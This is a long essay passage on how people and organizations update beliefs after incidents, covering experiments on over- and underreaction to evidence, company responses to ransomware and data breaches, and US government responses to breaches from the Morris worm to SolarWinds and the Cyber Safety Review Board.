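Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) argue in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people generally treat weak news as stronger than it is and strong news as weaker. People can usually tell which way a piece of news should move their beliefs, but only roughly how strong it is. If they know their estimate of its strength is rough, they adjust it toward a middling value.

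They tested this on 500 people with two decks of cards, a green one with more spades and a purple one with more diamonds. A computer chose a deck, with equal probability for each, and showed one card from it. Each participant estimated the probability that the card came from each deck. The researchers varied the proportions in the decks to create 16 strengths of evidence. The card pointed to the right deck about 50.5% of the time at the weakest strength and about 95% at the strongest.

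The strength of a card, S, is the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10, for example, gives a strength of about 2.3. On average, participants behaved as if the strength were

perceived strength = k × S^β, with k = 0.88 and β = 0.76

If both k and β were 1, participants would follow Bayes' rule exactly. If β were 0, they would react equally to every card. Because β lies between 0 and 1, their reactions grew with the strength of the evidence, but too slowly. Participants judged strength correctly at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, meaning a card that points to the right deck 64% of the time. They overreacted to less accurate cards, treating the weakest as about twice as strong as they were, and underreacted to more accurate ones.

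Earlier laboratory studies had mostly found underreaction. Augenblick and colleagues point out that when those studies showed people a single piece of evidence of this kind, it was always at least 60% accurate. The experiments therefore left out most of the range where overreaction occurs.

The table applies the formula to a security chief who thinks there is a 10% chance that break-ins by AI agents are common. A ratio of 1.6 matches the earlier example of a break-in somewhere among 10,000 firms. A ratio of 10 is close to the example in which the victim was one of only 100 firms like the chief's own.

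| True likelihood ratio | Perceived ratio | Correct new probability | Predicted new probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 10.9% | 11.4% |
| 1.6 | 1.64 | 15.1% | 15.4% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 53% | 37% |
| 20 | 7.6 | 69% | 46% |

For a weak anecdote with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, the predicted increase is about one and a half times the correct one, but the error is only half a percentage point. For strong evidence with a ratio of 10, the chief's estimate ends up 16 percentage points too low. Underreacting to strong evidence is therefore the much larger error, and an organization that worries only about overreacting to headlines could miss it.

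Many weak anecdotes can sway the chief more than a single careful report containing the same total evidence. Ten independent anecdotes with a ratio of 1.1 each should raise the chief's probability from 10% to 22%, but it reaches 33% if the chief overreacts to each one as it arrives. The single report would raise it to only 21%. The overreaction is larger if several anecdotes describe the same incident and the chief counts each as new evidence.

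This prediction depends on the chief judging each story separately. In a 2023 working version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues showed participants three cards at once and found that they gave too little weight to the number of cards. In another test in that version, participants could pay to see cards, and they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. A company with the same habit would buy too many sources of minor threat news and too few thorough investigations.

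The pattern also appeared outside the card game. In the published version, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning as a game went on. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of the result, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth. Prices of sports bets and of options on the American stock market moved too much when the outcome was far off and new information was weak. As the outcome approached and information became stronger, this overreaction disappeared or became underreaction. When the researchers repeated the card experiment with decks that were not equally likely, the main result held, although participants also somewhat underweighted the base rates.

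However, signal strength alone does not explain the hurricane results. The card formula predicts only small reactions to very weak news. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms, a report that some firm had suffered a break-in had a likelihood ratio of about 1.00004. If the formula holds that far below the range of the experiment, people would treat this ratio as about 1.0004, which would barely change their estimates, let alone their cash reserves. The theory assumes that people can judge the strength of evidence reasonably well, and Augenblick and colleagues accept that it can fail when those judgments are systematically biased. Vivid events probably cause such a bias. A manager who watches a storm destroy the next county may take it as strong evidence of future danger, although it is almost none. The formula also does not explain why the reaction fades, which is better explained by forgetting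 or declining salience.

How people react to evidence also depends on the question they are asked. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2024) gave participants the same information and asked about its hidden cause and about future outcomes. People underreacted when they inferred the cause and overreacted when they forecast the outcomes. A security chief may therefore give a board a more cautious answer about whether attackers have acquired a new capability than about how many attacks to expect next year, even when using the same evidence for both.

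Complexity, like vividness, may lead people to overreact. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, model people who first simplify a problem by attending to its most salient features and then process the information imprecisely. Their model predicts overreaction when the environment is complex and the evidence is noisy, as is the case with most early reports of a security incident.

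### Whether the disaster evidence applies to AI

Dessaint and Matray could call the managers' reaction a mistake because the risk of hurricanes had not changed. But the capabilities of AI systems are changing, so an AI incident can give new information about the risk, as the Hugging Face break-in did. A company that raised its estimate of the danger afterwards may have been right. In the previous section's example with two possible rates, a single event correctly raised the probability of a new and more dangerous period from 10% to about 41%.

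Gallagher notes that old floods would deserve less weight if the chance of flooding were changing. The forgetful neighbor in the flood example discounted the past by a fifth each year, close to the 19% in the model Escobar Rangel and Lévêque preferred for nuclear accidents. That discount is a mistake for floods with a constant rate, but it may be sensible for reactors whose design and supervision have changed. For attacks that depend on the latest AI models, a fifth a year could be too small a discount.

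When a company's AI security budget jumps after an incident and later falls, that does not prove the company overreacted, because the danger itself could have risen and then fallen. The same pattern in cash reserves after hurricanes, however, was good evidence of overreaction.

Gallagher's comparison of relevant and irrelevant floods is more useful here because we can apply it without knowing in advance how large the right reaction is. When an incident reveals a flaw in one login product, as in the previous section's example, firms that use the product should react more than firms that do not. If both groups buy the same new tools, at least one group is probably reacting to the story and giving too little weight to its own exposure. A firm that later stops paying for a monitor because its supplier has fixed the flaw is using evidence, but a firm that stops because the headlines have stopped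 is behaving like the homeowners who let their insurance lapse.

The habits of attention and memory behind these errors probably apply to AI too. Researchers found them in people listening to lists of names, basketball fans and professional money managers, and nothing about AI incidents suggests that security chiefs would be exempt. None of these researchers tested reactions to AI incidents, though, so the size of the effect there is unknown. It could be larger than for hurricanes, because security chiefs have nothing like the hurricane record, which goes back to 1850, to check their impressions against.

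Growing used to incidents may be more dangerous with AI than with hurricanes. Companies that stopped reacting after their second near miss acted sensibly, because the third hurricane contained no more information about future risk than the first. A third AI incident may involve a capability absent from the first two, and a company that has learned to ignore such news could miss it.

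## What companies change after a breach

The hurricane studies measured how companies reacted to a danger that had mostly missed them. Cyber breaches resemble AI incidents more closely than hurricanes do, and researchers have records of what companies bought, whom they tried to hire and how much cash they kept after a breach. Researchers can also compare companies that suffered a breach with companies that only heard about it. A company usually learns far more about its own risk from its own breach than from news of one at another company.

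### New products after ransomware

*The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) studied 102 American organizations that disclosed a ransomware attack in 2019 or 2020. The researchers matched each victim with an organization of similar headcount in the same narrow industry that had not reported an attack. A commercial database listed the security products each organization had installed in 2018, before the attacks, and in 2022, after them.

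The database sorts 507 security products into twelve categories, such as firewalls and email security. The researchers assigned these categories to the five functions in a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST): identifying what needs protection, protecting it, detecting attacks, responding to them and recovering.

Both groups added security products over the four years, so the attacks cannot explain the whole increase among the victims. The researchers therefore used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among the victims. The remainder measures the effect of an attack if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the attacks.

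| Average per organization | Attacked, 2018 → 2022 | Not attacked, 2018 → 2022 | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST functions covered (of 5) | 1.54 → 2.42 | 1.51 → 1.93 | +0.47 |
| Product categories covered (of 12) | 1.87 → 4.31 | 2.01 → 3.59 | +0.86 |
| Core categories covered (of 4) | 1.31 → 1.91 | 1.41 → 1.37 | +0.64 |
| Total security products | 2.43 → 6.51 | 2.46 → 5.11 | +1.51 |

The first three effects are statistically significant, but the fourth, on total products, is not. The attacked organizations may well have bought more products overall, but the data are consistent with anything from a slight decrease to about three extra products each. (The averages for total products imply an effect of 1.43, slightly different from the 1.51 in the paper's regression.)

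These organizations mostly filled gaps in their security, whereas a panicked organization might have added more tools against the last attack, such as a third antivirus program. Before the attacks they covered fewer than two of the twelve categories on average. The base rate of ransomware had probably already justified covering more, so their response looks more like overdue improvement than panic.

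The choice of categories is better evidence of good judgment than broader coverage alone, because an organization with products in only two categories will probably enter a new one whatever it buys. About three-quarters of the extra coverage was in four categories that the researchers consider most important: firewalls, control over who can log in, protection for laptops and other devices, and systems that collect and analyze security logs. The comparison group's coverage of those four did not grow.

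The response also lasted. The products were still on record in 2022, roughly two years or more after the attacks, whereas the companies in the hurricane study gave up their extra cash within 21 months. This may be partly because installed products tend to stay until somebody decides to remove them.

Hajizada and colleagues also found that victims shifted more than the comparison group toward the largest security vendors and toward vendors that sell several categories of product. Products from one vendor may work better together, but a famous name is also easy to defend to a board. This result is less reliable than the others. In 2022 the victims averaged 7.57 products from the largest vendors but only 6.51 security products in total, which is impossible if both counts cover the same products.

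The sample includes only victims that disclosed their attacks. A company that kept an attack secret had no customers or reporters asking what it had fixed, so it may have changed less. Some organizations in the comparison group may also have been attacked without disclosing it. If they improved their security too, the study underestimates the effect of an attack.

A count of products also leaves out how people use them. An unconfigured firewall counts as much as one that a specialist adjusts every week, and testing backups or deleting old accounts adds nothing to the count. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) use American hospital data to argue that some organizations adopt security practices mostly as symbols, and that this affects how much they benefit from their investments. An example of a symbolic investment is a homeowner putting up an alarm company's sticker without installing the alarm.

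### Security staff, lawyers and publicists

Job advertisements show part of the response that product counts miss. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, by Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, uses advertisements from 2010 to 2020 to compare 1,435 American organizations that had announced a data breach with 87,628 that had not. It covers the six months before and after each announcement.

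After a breach, the probability that an organization advertised at least one cybersecurity job in a given month rose by 2.1 percentage points relative to the comparison group. The increase was 1.3 points in the first three months and 3.4 in the next three. The probability of advertising a legal or public relations job also rose by 2.1 points. The researchers call the effect on security hiring small.

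They call security hiring substantive because it addresses the cause of a breach, and legal and public relations hiring symbolic because it addresses the symptoms. The second label is a little harsh. A company that has to notify its customers and answer lawsuits needs lawyers, even if it repairs its systems well.

The hiring did match the kind of breach. The probability of advertising a security job rose by 3.6 percentage points after hacking and card fraud. The researchers found no increase after the loss of paper documents or portable devices, which a network specialist could have done little to prevent. The companies were much more selective in their response than the homeowners who bought flood insurance after watching a distant flood on television.

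Publicity also seems to have pushed companies to fix the cause of the problem, even though the attention a risk gets is usually a poor guide to its size. When a breach caused a sharp rise in news coverage and Google searches, organizations shifted their hiring toward security staff and away from lawyers and publicists. The seriousness of a breach did not fully explain its coverage. When Bana and colleagues excluded the 21 breaches that had exposed more than a million records, the correlation between news coverage and the number of records exposed was only 0.09.

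Job advertisements show that a company wants to hire, but not whether it does. They also miss outsourcing, so a company that responded to a breach by paying an outside security firm would appear to have done nothing.

### Breaches that change little

Many companies do not plan to spend more on security even after they are breached. Each year the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, surveys about 600 breached organizations for IBM, which sells security products. IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025) reported that 49% planned to invest in security after their breach, down from 63% in 2024. The figure rose to 64% a year later, according to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026).

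The 2025 result is poor evidence of a trend, because each survey covers a new set of breaches and differences between those sets could explain the dip. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce swings of 14 and 15 points if the surveys were random samples of 600. A more reliable finding is that even in the two better years, more than a third of breached organizations had no such plans.

Some companies that barely raised their security spending after a breach may have been right. A company that already spends a sensible amount can still be unlucky, and one more incident of a familiar kind justifies little extra spending.

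Companies also may not carry out their plans, so it helps to ask what they have already done. Shaikh and Siponen (2023), in *Organizational Learning from Cybersecurity Performance*, analyzed 722 answers to the British government's breaches survey from 2018 to 2020. Each organization described its most disruptive breach of the past year and what it had done since to prevent another. Only 4.2% of them, or about 30, reported that they had increased spending on cybersecurity. No organization in the three industry groups that included health care, entertainment and utilities reported an increase.

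Most of these breaches cost little. The average answer on the survey's cost scale fell near the £1,000 to £5,000 bracket, while the average breach in IBM's 2026 sample cost $4.99 million. The other 96% may still have made changes that don't require a larger budget, such as to passwords, access rights or backup plans.

Organizations were more likely to increase spending after costlier breaches. The survey sorted costs into twelve brackets, and each step up raised the odds of a spending increase by about 27%. The odds would therefore be roughly three times as high after a breach costing £100,000–£500,000 as after one costing £1,000–£5,000. This is broadly reasonable, since an expensive breach reveals more about possible losses than a cheap one. Even so, the average response was very weak, which suggests inertia more than alarm.

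Shaikh and Siponen also report that cost had a stronger effect when an outsider, such as a bank or a customer, had discovered the breach. This would make sense, because a company that learns of a breach from its bank also learns that its own detection failed. But the evidence is thin. The paper's p-value of 0.044 is just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but it comes from a one-sided test. A standard two-sided test gives about 0.09, and the whole analysis depends on about 30 organizations that raised their spending.

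When companies plan to spend more, they mostly choose familiar controls. In IBM's *India Records its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach 2026* (2026), the most common planned investments were incident response (67%), detection tools (51%) and control over logins and access (49%). AI security and governance tools came fourth, at 39%.

### Cash and canceled projects

A breach can also change a company's finances outside the security budget. Garg (2020), in *Cybersecurity breaches and cash holdings*, found that breached American companies raised their cash reserves from 23% of assets to 26.87%, and kept building them for up to three years. The increase was several times the average among companies that a hurricane had narrowly missed.

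A breached company has better reasons to hold cash than a company that escaped a storm. The retailer Target reportedly lost more than $200 million to its 2013 breach, committed another $100 million to new technology, and later paid $18.5 million to settle with 47 states. A cash reserve helps a company survive another breach but doesn't prevent one.

The money companies spend after a breach may come at the expense of other work. Rana, Singh and colleagues (2025) examined 928 breach disclosures among 355 listed American companies and found that research and development spending fell relative to sales over the following two to five years. The drop was larger in high-technology companies and smaller in service companies. Hajizada and colleagues cite research by Wang and co-authors, who found that breached companies spend more on information technology overall but start fewer new projects. Having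 fewer new projects could make a company less safe if a postponed project would have replaced an old, hard-to-defend system.

### Someone else's breach

In 2017, the credit bureau Equifax announced that attackers might have taken the data of more than 140 million Americans. The breach did not affect the operations of Fair Isaac, a credit-scoring company, but Fair Isaac still hired a new chief information officer and increased its investment in cybersecurity. This reaction was easy to defend because the two businesses were similar, so any sensible reference class for Fair Isaac would include Equifax.

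Garg found that after a breach, cash reserves also rose at similar companies in the same industry, at the victim's suppliers, and at companies headquartered within 100 miles. The suppliers had a practical reason to hold more cash, since a customer in trouble may order less. Companies in the same industry might reasonably expect the same attackers.

The reaction of nearby companies is harder to justify. Distance matters with hurricanes, but the distance between two headquarters makes no difference to a hacker on another continent. Neighbors may have some reason to worry if they share customers or service providers. If they don't, holding extra cash looks like the same error that the near-miss companies made after hurricanes. Garg's results are about cash, though, so they don't show whether these companies changed their security.

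In May 2026 the Ponemon Institute went back to the organizations in IBM's sample and asked about news of AI models with advanced hacking abilities. IBM reports that 85% planned to increase security spending after learning of these abilities, compared with 64% who had planned to do so after their own breach. The news may have warranted the stronger response because it was about a change in what attackers could do, even though an organization's own breach is usually stronger evidence. All of these organizations had recently suffered a breach, so the survey cannot show how companies without one reacted to the news.

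### Copying other companies

A security manager who can't estimate the benefit of a purchase may buy what other managers buy. Economists who study reputational herding explain this as self-protection, because a manager whose purchase turns out badly shares the blame if others made the same choice, instead of taking all of it.

For *To Calculate or To Follow Others*, Shao, Siponen and Pahnila sent questionnaires to security managers at 1,042 Finnish companies and received 106 usable replies. Managers who believed they had a good reputation were more likely to set aside their own views when deciding whether to adopt a security management standard. Those who set aside their own views also used the standard more.

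The survey is modest evidence of herding. It covered the use of standards, not purchases, and its measure of reputation relied on managers' answers about their own. Its measure of herding was whether a manager said a decision was "not totally based on my own preferences", which could also be true if a boss or regulator had made the decision. The strongest predictor of using a standard was the manager's confidence in predicting its benefits, so calculation seems to have mattered more than imitation.

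*Shall We Follow?* (Shao, Siponen and Liu, 2020) applied the same theory to managers' investment decisions, and Hajizada and colleagues cite it as evidence that managers follow others when choosing security products. But researchers disagree about who herds. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, a study of business decisions in general, finds that people with a high reputation are less likely to follow the crowd, because they trust their own information more and can better survive a mistake.

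Copying other companies can make sense, since they may know something useful, but the number of buyers can make the evidence for a product look much stronger than it is. Suppose 50 companies buy the same monitoring tool after a breach, but only two of them tested it and the other 48 copied those two. A manager who sees 50 endorsements is relying on the judgment of two companies. If those two were reacting to a headline, the whole industry could spend money on the wrong thing without any single company appearing to overreact.

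### Whether reacting prevents the next breach

A company that waits for a breach before investing in security at least learns where attackers get in. Shaikh and Siponen note that this can be cost-effective for companies that cannot afford to prevent everything. But Kwon and Johnson (2014) found that spending in advance worked better in hospitals. They used data from 2005 to 2009 on the investments and breaches of 2,386 American health care organizations. According to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, they define a proactive investment as one made before a breach or other problem, and a reactive investment as one made in response.

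In a statistical model of the risk of security failure over time, proactive security investments were associated with lower failure rates than reactive ones and were more cost-effective. Johnson, in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, concludes that health care organizations should "stop chasing the past".

This advice may go further than the evidence. Hospitals that invest early may also have better managers, and hospitals that invest after a breach have already shown that they are easy or attractive targets. Either difference could produce a gap in failure rates even if early and late investment worked equally well. A hospital that has just suffered a breach must also choose between reacting and doing nothing, and comparing early with late investment doesn't show which is better.

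Waiting for incidents before investing in security can also hide the need to invest. *Proactive vs. reactive investment in information security management* describes a simulation of organizations that invest in incident response only after incidents become frequent, severe or costly enough. The delay left them without enough ability to respond, and a self-reinforcing loop kept their managers from seeing the risk. Such a loop could arise if a company finds few intrusions because few people are looking for them, and its managers conclude from the low count that they need no more staff.

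Hajizada and colleagues measured security products and Bana and colleagues measured job advertisements, but neither group measured whether these changes made later breaches rarer or less costly. Better evidence would come from following breached companies for years and comparing later losses between those that changed a lot and those that changed little. Hajizada and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gandal and co-authors, who found that companies with security products already in place were significantly less likely to suffer a data breach. This suggests that the broader coverage after ransomware attacks is useful, if products bought in response to an attack work as well as those bought before one.

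*Where is IT in Information Security?*, which followed 260 listed American companies for eight years, found that investing in security measures may not prevent breaches effectively unless companies also become more aware of threats and defenses. Kwon and Johnson found that proactive spending improved security less when hospitals were under external pressure, and they suggest that voluntary investments do more good than imposed ones.

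## What governments change after a landmark breach

Some of the outside pressure on companies comes from governments, which also revise their priorities after single events. A government that reacts badly to a breach can misdirect a whole industry's spending for years, while a company that reacts badly mostly harms itself and its customers.

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, rare and harmful event that changes what policymakers discuss. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of these change which issues dominate the agenda in their field, and that interest groups often try to widen or contain the issue. The idea comes from John Kingdon's theory that problems, ready-made proposals and political conditions develop separately until someone joins them. *Agenda Setting and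 the Policy Process* explains that a disaster can open a "window of opportunity" for doing so.

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe a different process, the availability cascade, in which people repeat a fear and each repetition makes the danger easier to recall and therefore more believable. Some people repeat it because they assume others know something, and some because disagreeing would hurt their social standing. Activists, called availability entrepreneurs in the paper, may start a cascade on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns sometimes do good, but they wanted to insulate civil servants more from public demands. They also proposed a public database of scientific information about risks, which would make base rates easier to find.

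The two accounts lead to different expectations about new rules. If a breach mainly opens a window, the rules should appear quickly, because they come from proposals drafted before it. If it sets off a cascade, the rules should target the features of the breach that people keep repeating, and support for them should fade as coverage does. Both can happen at once, as when an official uses a frightening story to promote an old proposal.

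Four American cases allow a rough test.

| Breach | First major measure | Time from disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | A national emergency response team | About 2 weeks |
| Office of Personnel Management, 2015 | A 30-day "cyber sprint" | About 1 week |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Executive Order 14028 | 5 months |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | A security directive for pipelines | About 3 weeks |

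Much of the evidence about them comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

### The Morris worm

On the evening of November 2, 1988, a program began copying itself across the Internet, then a research network of about 60,000 computers. According to GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), it was the first such program to spread over a network without help from users. It guessed passwords, exploited two software flaws, and used a feature that let trusted machines connect without a password. It destroyed no files, but it slowed thousands of computers and took up days of their managers' time.

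Nobody had a base rate for such an event or could say afterward how large this one had been. Newspapers reported 6,000 infected computers, a figure that apparently came from applying an estimated 10% infection rate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to the whole Internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users put the number between 1,000 and 3,000, and the cost between $100,000 and $10 million. Two government laboratories put their own combined losses at $172,500, so if those figures were right, the low end of the cost range must be too low.

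The weaknesses were better known than the threat. In an earlier study of more than 100 password files, researchers had guessed up to 30% of the passwords by trying the account name and a few variations.

On November 8, researchers and officials met to review the attack, and participants from major sites called for a central place to report problems and get fixes. Within days, DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that had started the network, set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT). It had five people at Carnegie Mellon University and more than 100 specialists on call, but it could not require anyone to follow its advice.

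CERT appeared as fast as the focusing-event account predicts, but it does not seem to have been an old proposal, since GAO found that there had been no plans or procedures for such an emergency. Its founders designed it to coordinate the response to any serious flaw, whereas one might expect a cascade to produce a body designed only to stop worms. The two bills that members of Congress introduced against computer viruses and sabotage matched the event more closely.

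GAO thought these steps were not enough. In November and December 1988, intruders entered several sites through a different flaw, for which a fix had existed since October. One site had installed the fix on many of its computers but not on the one the intruders used, and another was still waiting for its supplier's version. GAO wanted a group of federal agencies to set security policy for the whole Internet. In July 1989, a GAO director told Congress that many connected computers had become more secure, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported.

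DARPA expected to fund CERT for three to five years, until the people it served valued it enough to find other money. The team was still working at Carnegie Mellon decades later, and many countries had set up similar teams.

### The personnel office breach and the cyber sprint

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the US government's personnel files, disclosed that hackers had stolen records on more than 20 million people. The hackers had used login details stolen from a contractor. Federal Times' *Cyber sprint increases use of two factor authentication* (2015) explains that these were enough because OPM did not require two-factor authentication, a login check that requires a second proof of identity, such as a card or code.

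An audit issued four months earlier had already identified this weakness, finding that more than 5 million government users could open ordinary accounts with only a username and password. That number measures exposure, not how often hackers would use such accounts. But an official who knew it had good reason to fix the logins without waiting for a base rate.

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, began the sprint on June 12. It told agencies to fix critical flaws, search for signs of intruders, identify their most important information, reduce the number of accounts with special privileges, and strengthen their logins.

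According to Federal News Network's *Analysis of Preliminary Results of 30-day cyber sprint* (2015), the share of civilian agency users with strong authentication rose from 42% to 72%, and the share among users with special privileges rose from 33% to nearly 75%. The overall share later passed 80%. Agencies probably already had the means to improve their logins but lacked a reason to hurry, as the focusing-event account would predict.

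However, only 14 of 24 agencies met OMB's authentication goals, according to Defense Daily's *OMB releases cyber sprint results*. The figures come from the government that ordered the sprint, and they measure how people logged in, not how many break-ins the change prevented. Still, the gain did not disappear when the 30 days ended, and a year after the breach OPM reported that it had completed two-factor authentication for all its users.

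### SolarWinds and Executive Order 14028

In February 2020, Russian hackers began hiding code in updates to a network-monitoring program made by SolarWinds. Nearly 18,000 customers, including federal agencies, received an infected update. The government disclosed the breach that December, and President Biden responded in May 2021 with Executive Order 14028, on improving the nation's cybersecurity.

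The base rates suggested that ordinary problems were more common. GAO's *Implementation of Executive Order Requirements Is Essential to Address Key Actions* (2024) records that federal agencies reported an average of about 31,500 incidents a year from 2017 to 2022. It lists misuse by authorized staff, phishing, attacks through websites, and lost or stolen equipment as examples of how the 2022 incidents began. Supply-chain compromise ranked last in the Cyentia Institute's main dataset. Severity also mattered, because one infected update that reaches many agencies can do more harm than thousands of lost laptops.

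The order covered much more than the attack. Of the 55 requirements GAO examined, the largest group, 17, addressed the breach by dealing with the security of the software supply chain. The other 38 dealt with such matters as modernizing old systems, sharing information about threats and detecting intruders sooner. Auditors already wanted much of this other work done. The order directly addressed five of the ten actions that GAO had called critical in 2018, two years before the SolarWinds breach was discovered.

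By March 2024, agencies had fully completed 49 of the 55 requirements. The requirements were mostly tasks for the few agencies in charge, such as publishing guidance or issuing instructions, and an agency could complete its task without making any computer safer. One unfinished task was to list the kinds of software that count as critical. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) missed its own September 2023 deadline for publishing the list and did not set another, partly because it doubted the quality of its data.

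The rule that most directly addressed the attack took years to arrive, and OMB later rescinded it. The order told OMB to make agencies buy software only from suppliers that attested, or formally declared, that they followed secure development practices. OMB did this through memos in 2022 and 2023, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026). The government did not issue the standard form until March 2024, more than three years after the breach came to light.

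In January 2026, under President Trump, OMB withdrew the requirement. In its new memo, OMB called the old process "unproven and burdensome", according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). Lipner, the head of the industry group SAFECode, disagrees about the burden. He argues in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that any company with a mature security program could meet the requirement, and that its main fault was covering only some of the recommended practices.

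The fairer criticism of supplier declarations is that they are unproven. They offer weak protection against hackers who have already broken into the supplier, and GAO's audit did not test whether they reduced breaches. The executive order remains in force, and agencies may still use the old forms, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026).

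### Colonial Pipeline

In May 2021, a few days before Biden signed the order, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel line to the East Coast. The company paid the attackers $4.4 million. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they got in through an outdated remote-access profile without two-factor authentication. A similar gap had let hackers into OPM.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, also oversees pipeline security. Before the attack, it relied on voluntary guidelines and reviews. GAO's *TSA Is Taking Steps to Address Some Pipeline Security Program Weaknesses* (2021) notes that auditors had reported problems with TSA's oversight in 2018 and 2019. According to HSToday, one problem was that TSA ranked pipelines by risk but had not fully documented its data and assumptions, and no outside expert had reviewed the method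 since 2007. TSA therefore had no reliable estimate of pipeline risk to update after the attack.

TSA issued one directive in May and another in July. It could act this quickly because the law lets it issue security directives without first asking for public comment. The July directive specified which controls operators had to use. Some of its requirements were difficult to apply to the systems that run pipelines, which are harder to change than office computers. Operators asked for so many exceptions and extensions that they overwhelmed TSA's cybersecurity staff, according to SecurityWeek.

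A year later, TSA (2022) replaced the prescriptive rules with performance-based ones, which set a result and let each operator propose how to reach it. For example, an operator must keep its office network and its pipeline controls separate enough that trouble in one does not endanger the other. At a later hearing, TSA officials acknowledged mistakes in the first directives and said that work with the industry had corrected them. The Record reports that railroad and gas company representatives at the same hearing still complained of confusion and of rules that duplicated those of other regulators.

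The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, concluded that TSA's 2021 directives should make pipelines safer if operators followed them (DHS OIG, 2023). But TSA had not ensured that all operators did so on time, and it had no formal system for tracking compliance (HSToday).

In January 2024, GAO reported that the directives did not align with leading practices against ransomware, although a ransomware attack had prompted them. By that November, GAO counted one of its six recommendations as implemented, one as partly addressed, and four as not addressed.

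The directives are emergency measures that expire after a year unless renewed, but TSA has renewed them repeatedly. It has also issued directives for freight and passenger railroads, according to GAO's *TSA Is Taking Steps to Enhance Cybersecurity, but Additional Actions Are Needed* (2024). TSA proposed a permanent rule in November 2024 but was still administering the pipeline directives in January 2026, according to a TSA filing (2026).

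The yearly deadline may have helped, because TSA acted before it knew which rules would work and had to reconsider them each time they were due to expire. It replaced the prescriptive rules at the first of these deadlines.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Executive Order 14028 also created the Cyber Safety Review Board to learn from major breaches. Its model was the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates every major air accident and publishes the causes. Congress funds the air-safety board and the law requires its investigations, but the cyber board had neither advantage. ProPublica describes it as 15 unpaid volunteers, eight from government and seven from companies, without full-time staff, dedicated funding or the power to demand evidence.

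Biden ordered the Cyber Safety Review Board to begin with the SolarWinds breach, but the board never reviewed it. When the board started work in 2022, DHS asked it to examine a newly discovered flaw in Log4j, software used by millions of computers. The board's chair, Robert Silvers, argued that others had already studied SolarWinds closely and that the board should focus on incidents where there was more to learn. Its Log4j review made 19 recommendations and found that the flaw had not led to any significant attacks on critical infrastructure.

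That argument is weaker because the earlier studies left out important causes. ProPublica found that Microsoft had known about one of the flaws the SolarWinds hackers used and had declined to fix it, and that no public government review had examined this. Senator Ron Wyden thinks real oversight might have prevented a 2023 breach in which Chinese hackers used other Microsoft weaknesses to read senior officials' email. DHS replies that the two breaches were quite different and that a SolarWinds review would not necessarily have uncovered the weaknesses used in 2023.

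GAO concluded in a draft audit that the board had not carried out the president's instruction to review SolarWinds. After DHS objected, GAO marked the review as fully implemented in the final version. In place of a review by the board, it accepted the Log4j report, which mentions SolarWinds only once outside its footnotes, and an unpublished White House review that GAO had not seen. At least one of the 49 requirements counted as completed is therefore doubtful.

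The board was more useful when it investigated the 2023 email breach. It concluded that the intrusion "should never have happened" and criticized Microsoft's security culture. Microsoft said it would follow all of the board's recommendations. This is the best evidence that such a board can change something, although Microsoft's promise does not show that its customers became safer.

In January 2025, the new Trump administration dismissed the members of every DHS advisory committee, including the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB). The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* quotes a memo that describes the dismissals as a way to stop "the misuse of resources". The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked group that had broken into American telephone networks. In Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's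 cyber bench* (2025), a dismissed member said the board had needed a few years to work out how to investigate. A former member expected any replacements to start from scratch.

The board was still empty in November 2026, when Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency all suffered serious computer failures within six days. Hanson (2026) notes in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that those affected were largely left to investigate themselves. A full board might not have helped, since none of its three reviews had covered an accidental failure. Members of Congress have proposed two successors that would also investigate AI incidents. One of them, which Johnson (2026) describes in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, would have the power to demand evidence. Both bills will lapse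 unless they pass by January 3, 2027.

The board's lack of authority does not fully explain its end, because CERT had no authority either. But CERT had a permanent staff at a university and handled a steady stream of problems. The board could take a case only when a senior official assigned one, and a new administration could dismiss its members with a memo. The members saw this danger and recommended in October 2022 that Congress write the board into law. DHS published a draft bill the next year. By mid-2024 the bill still had no sponsor, apparently because the support that the SolarWinds breach had created for an executive order three years earlier was not enough for a law.

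### Common weaknesses and the last attack

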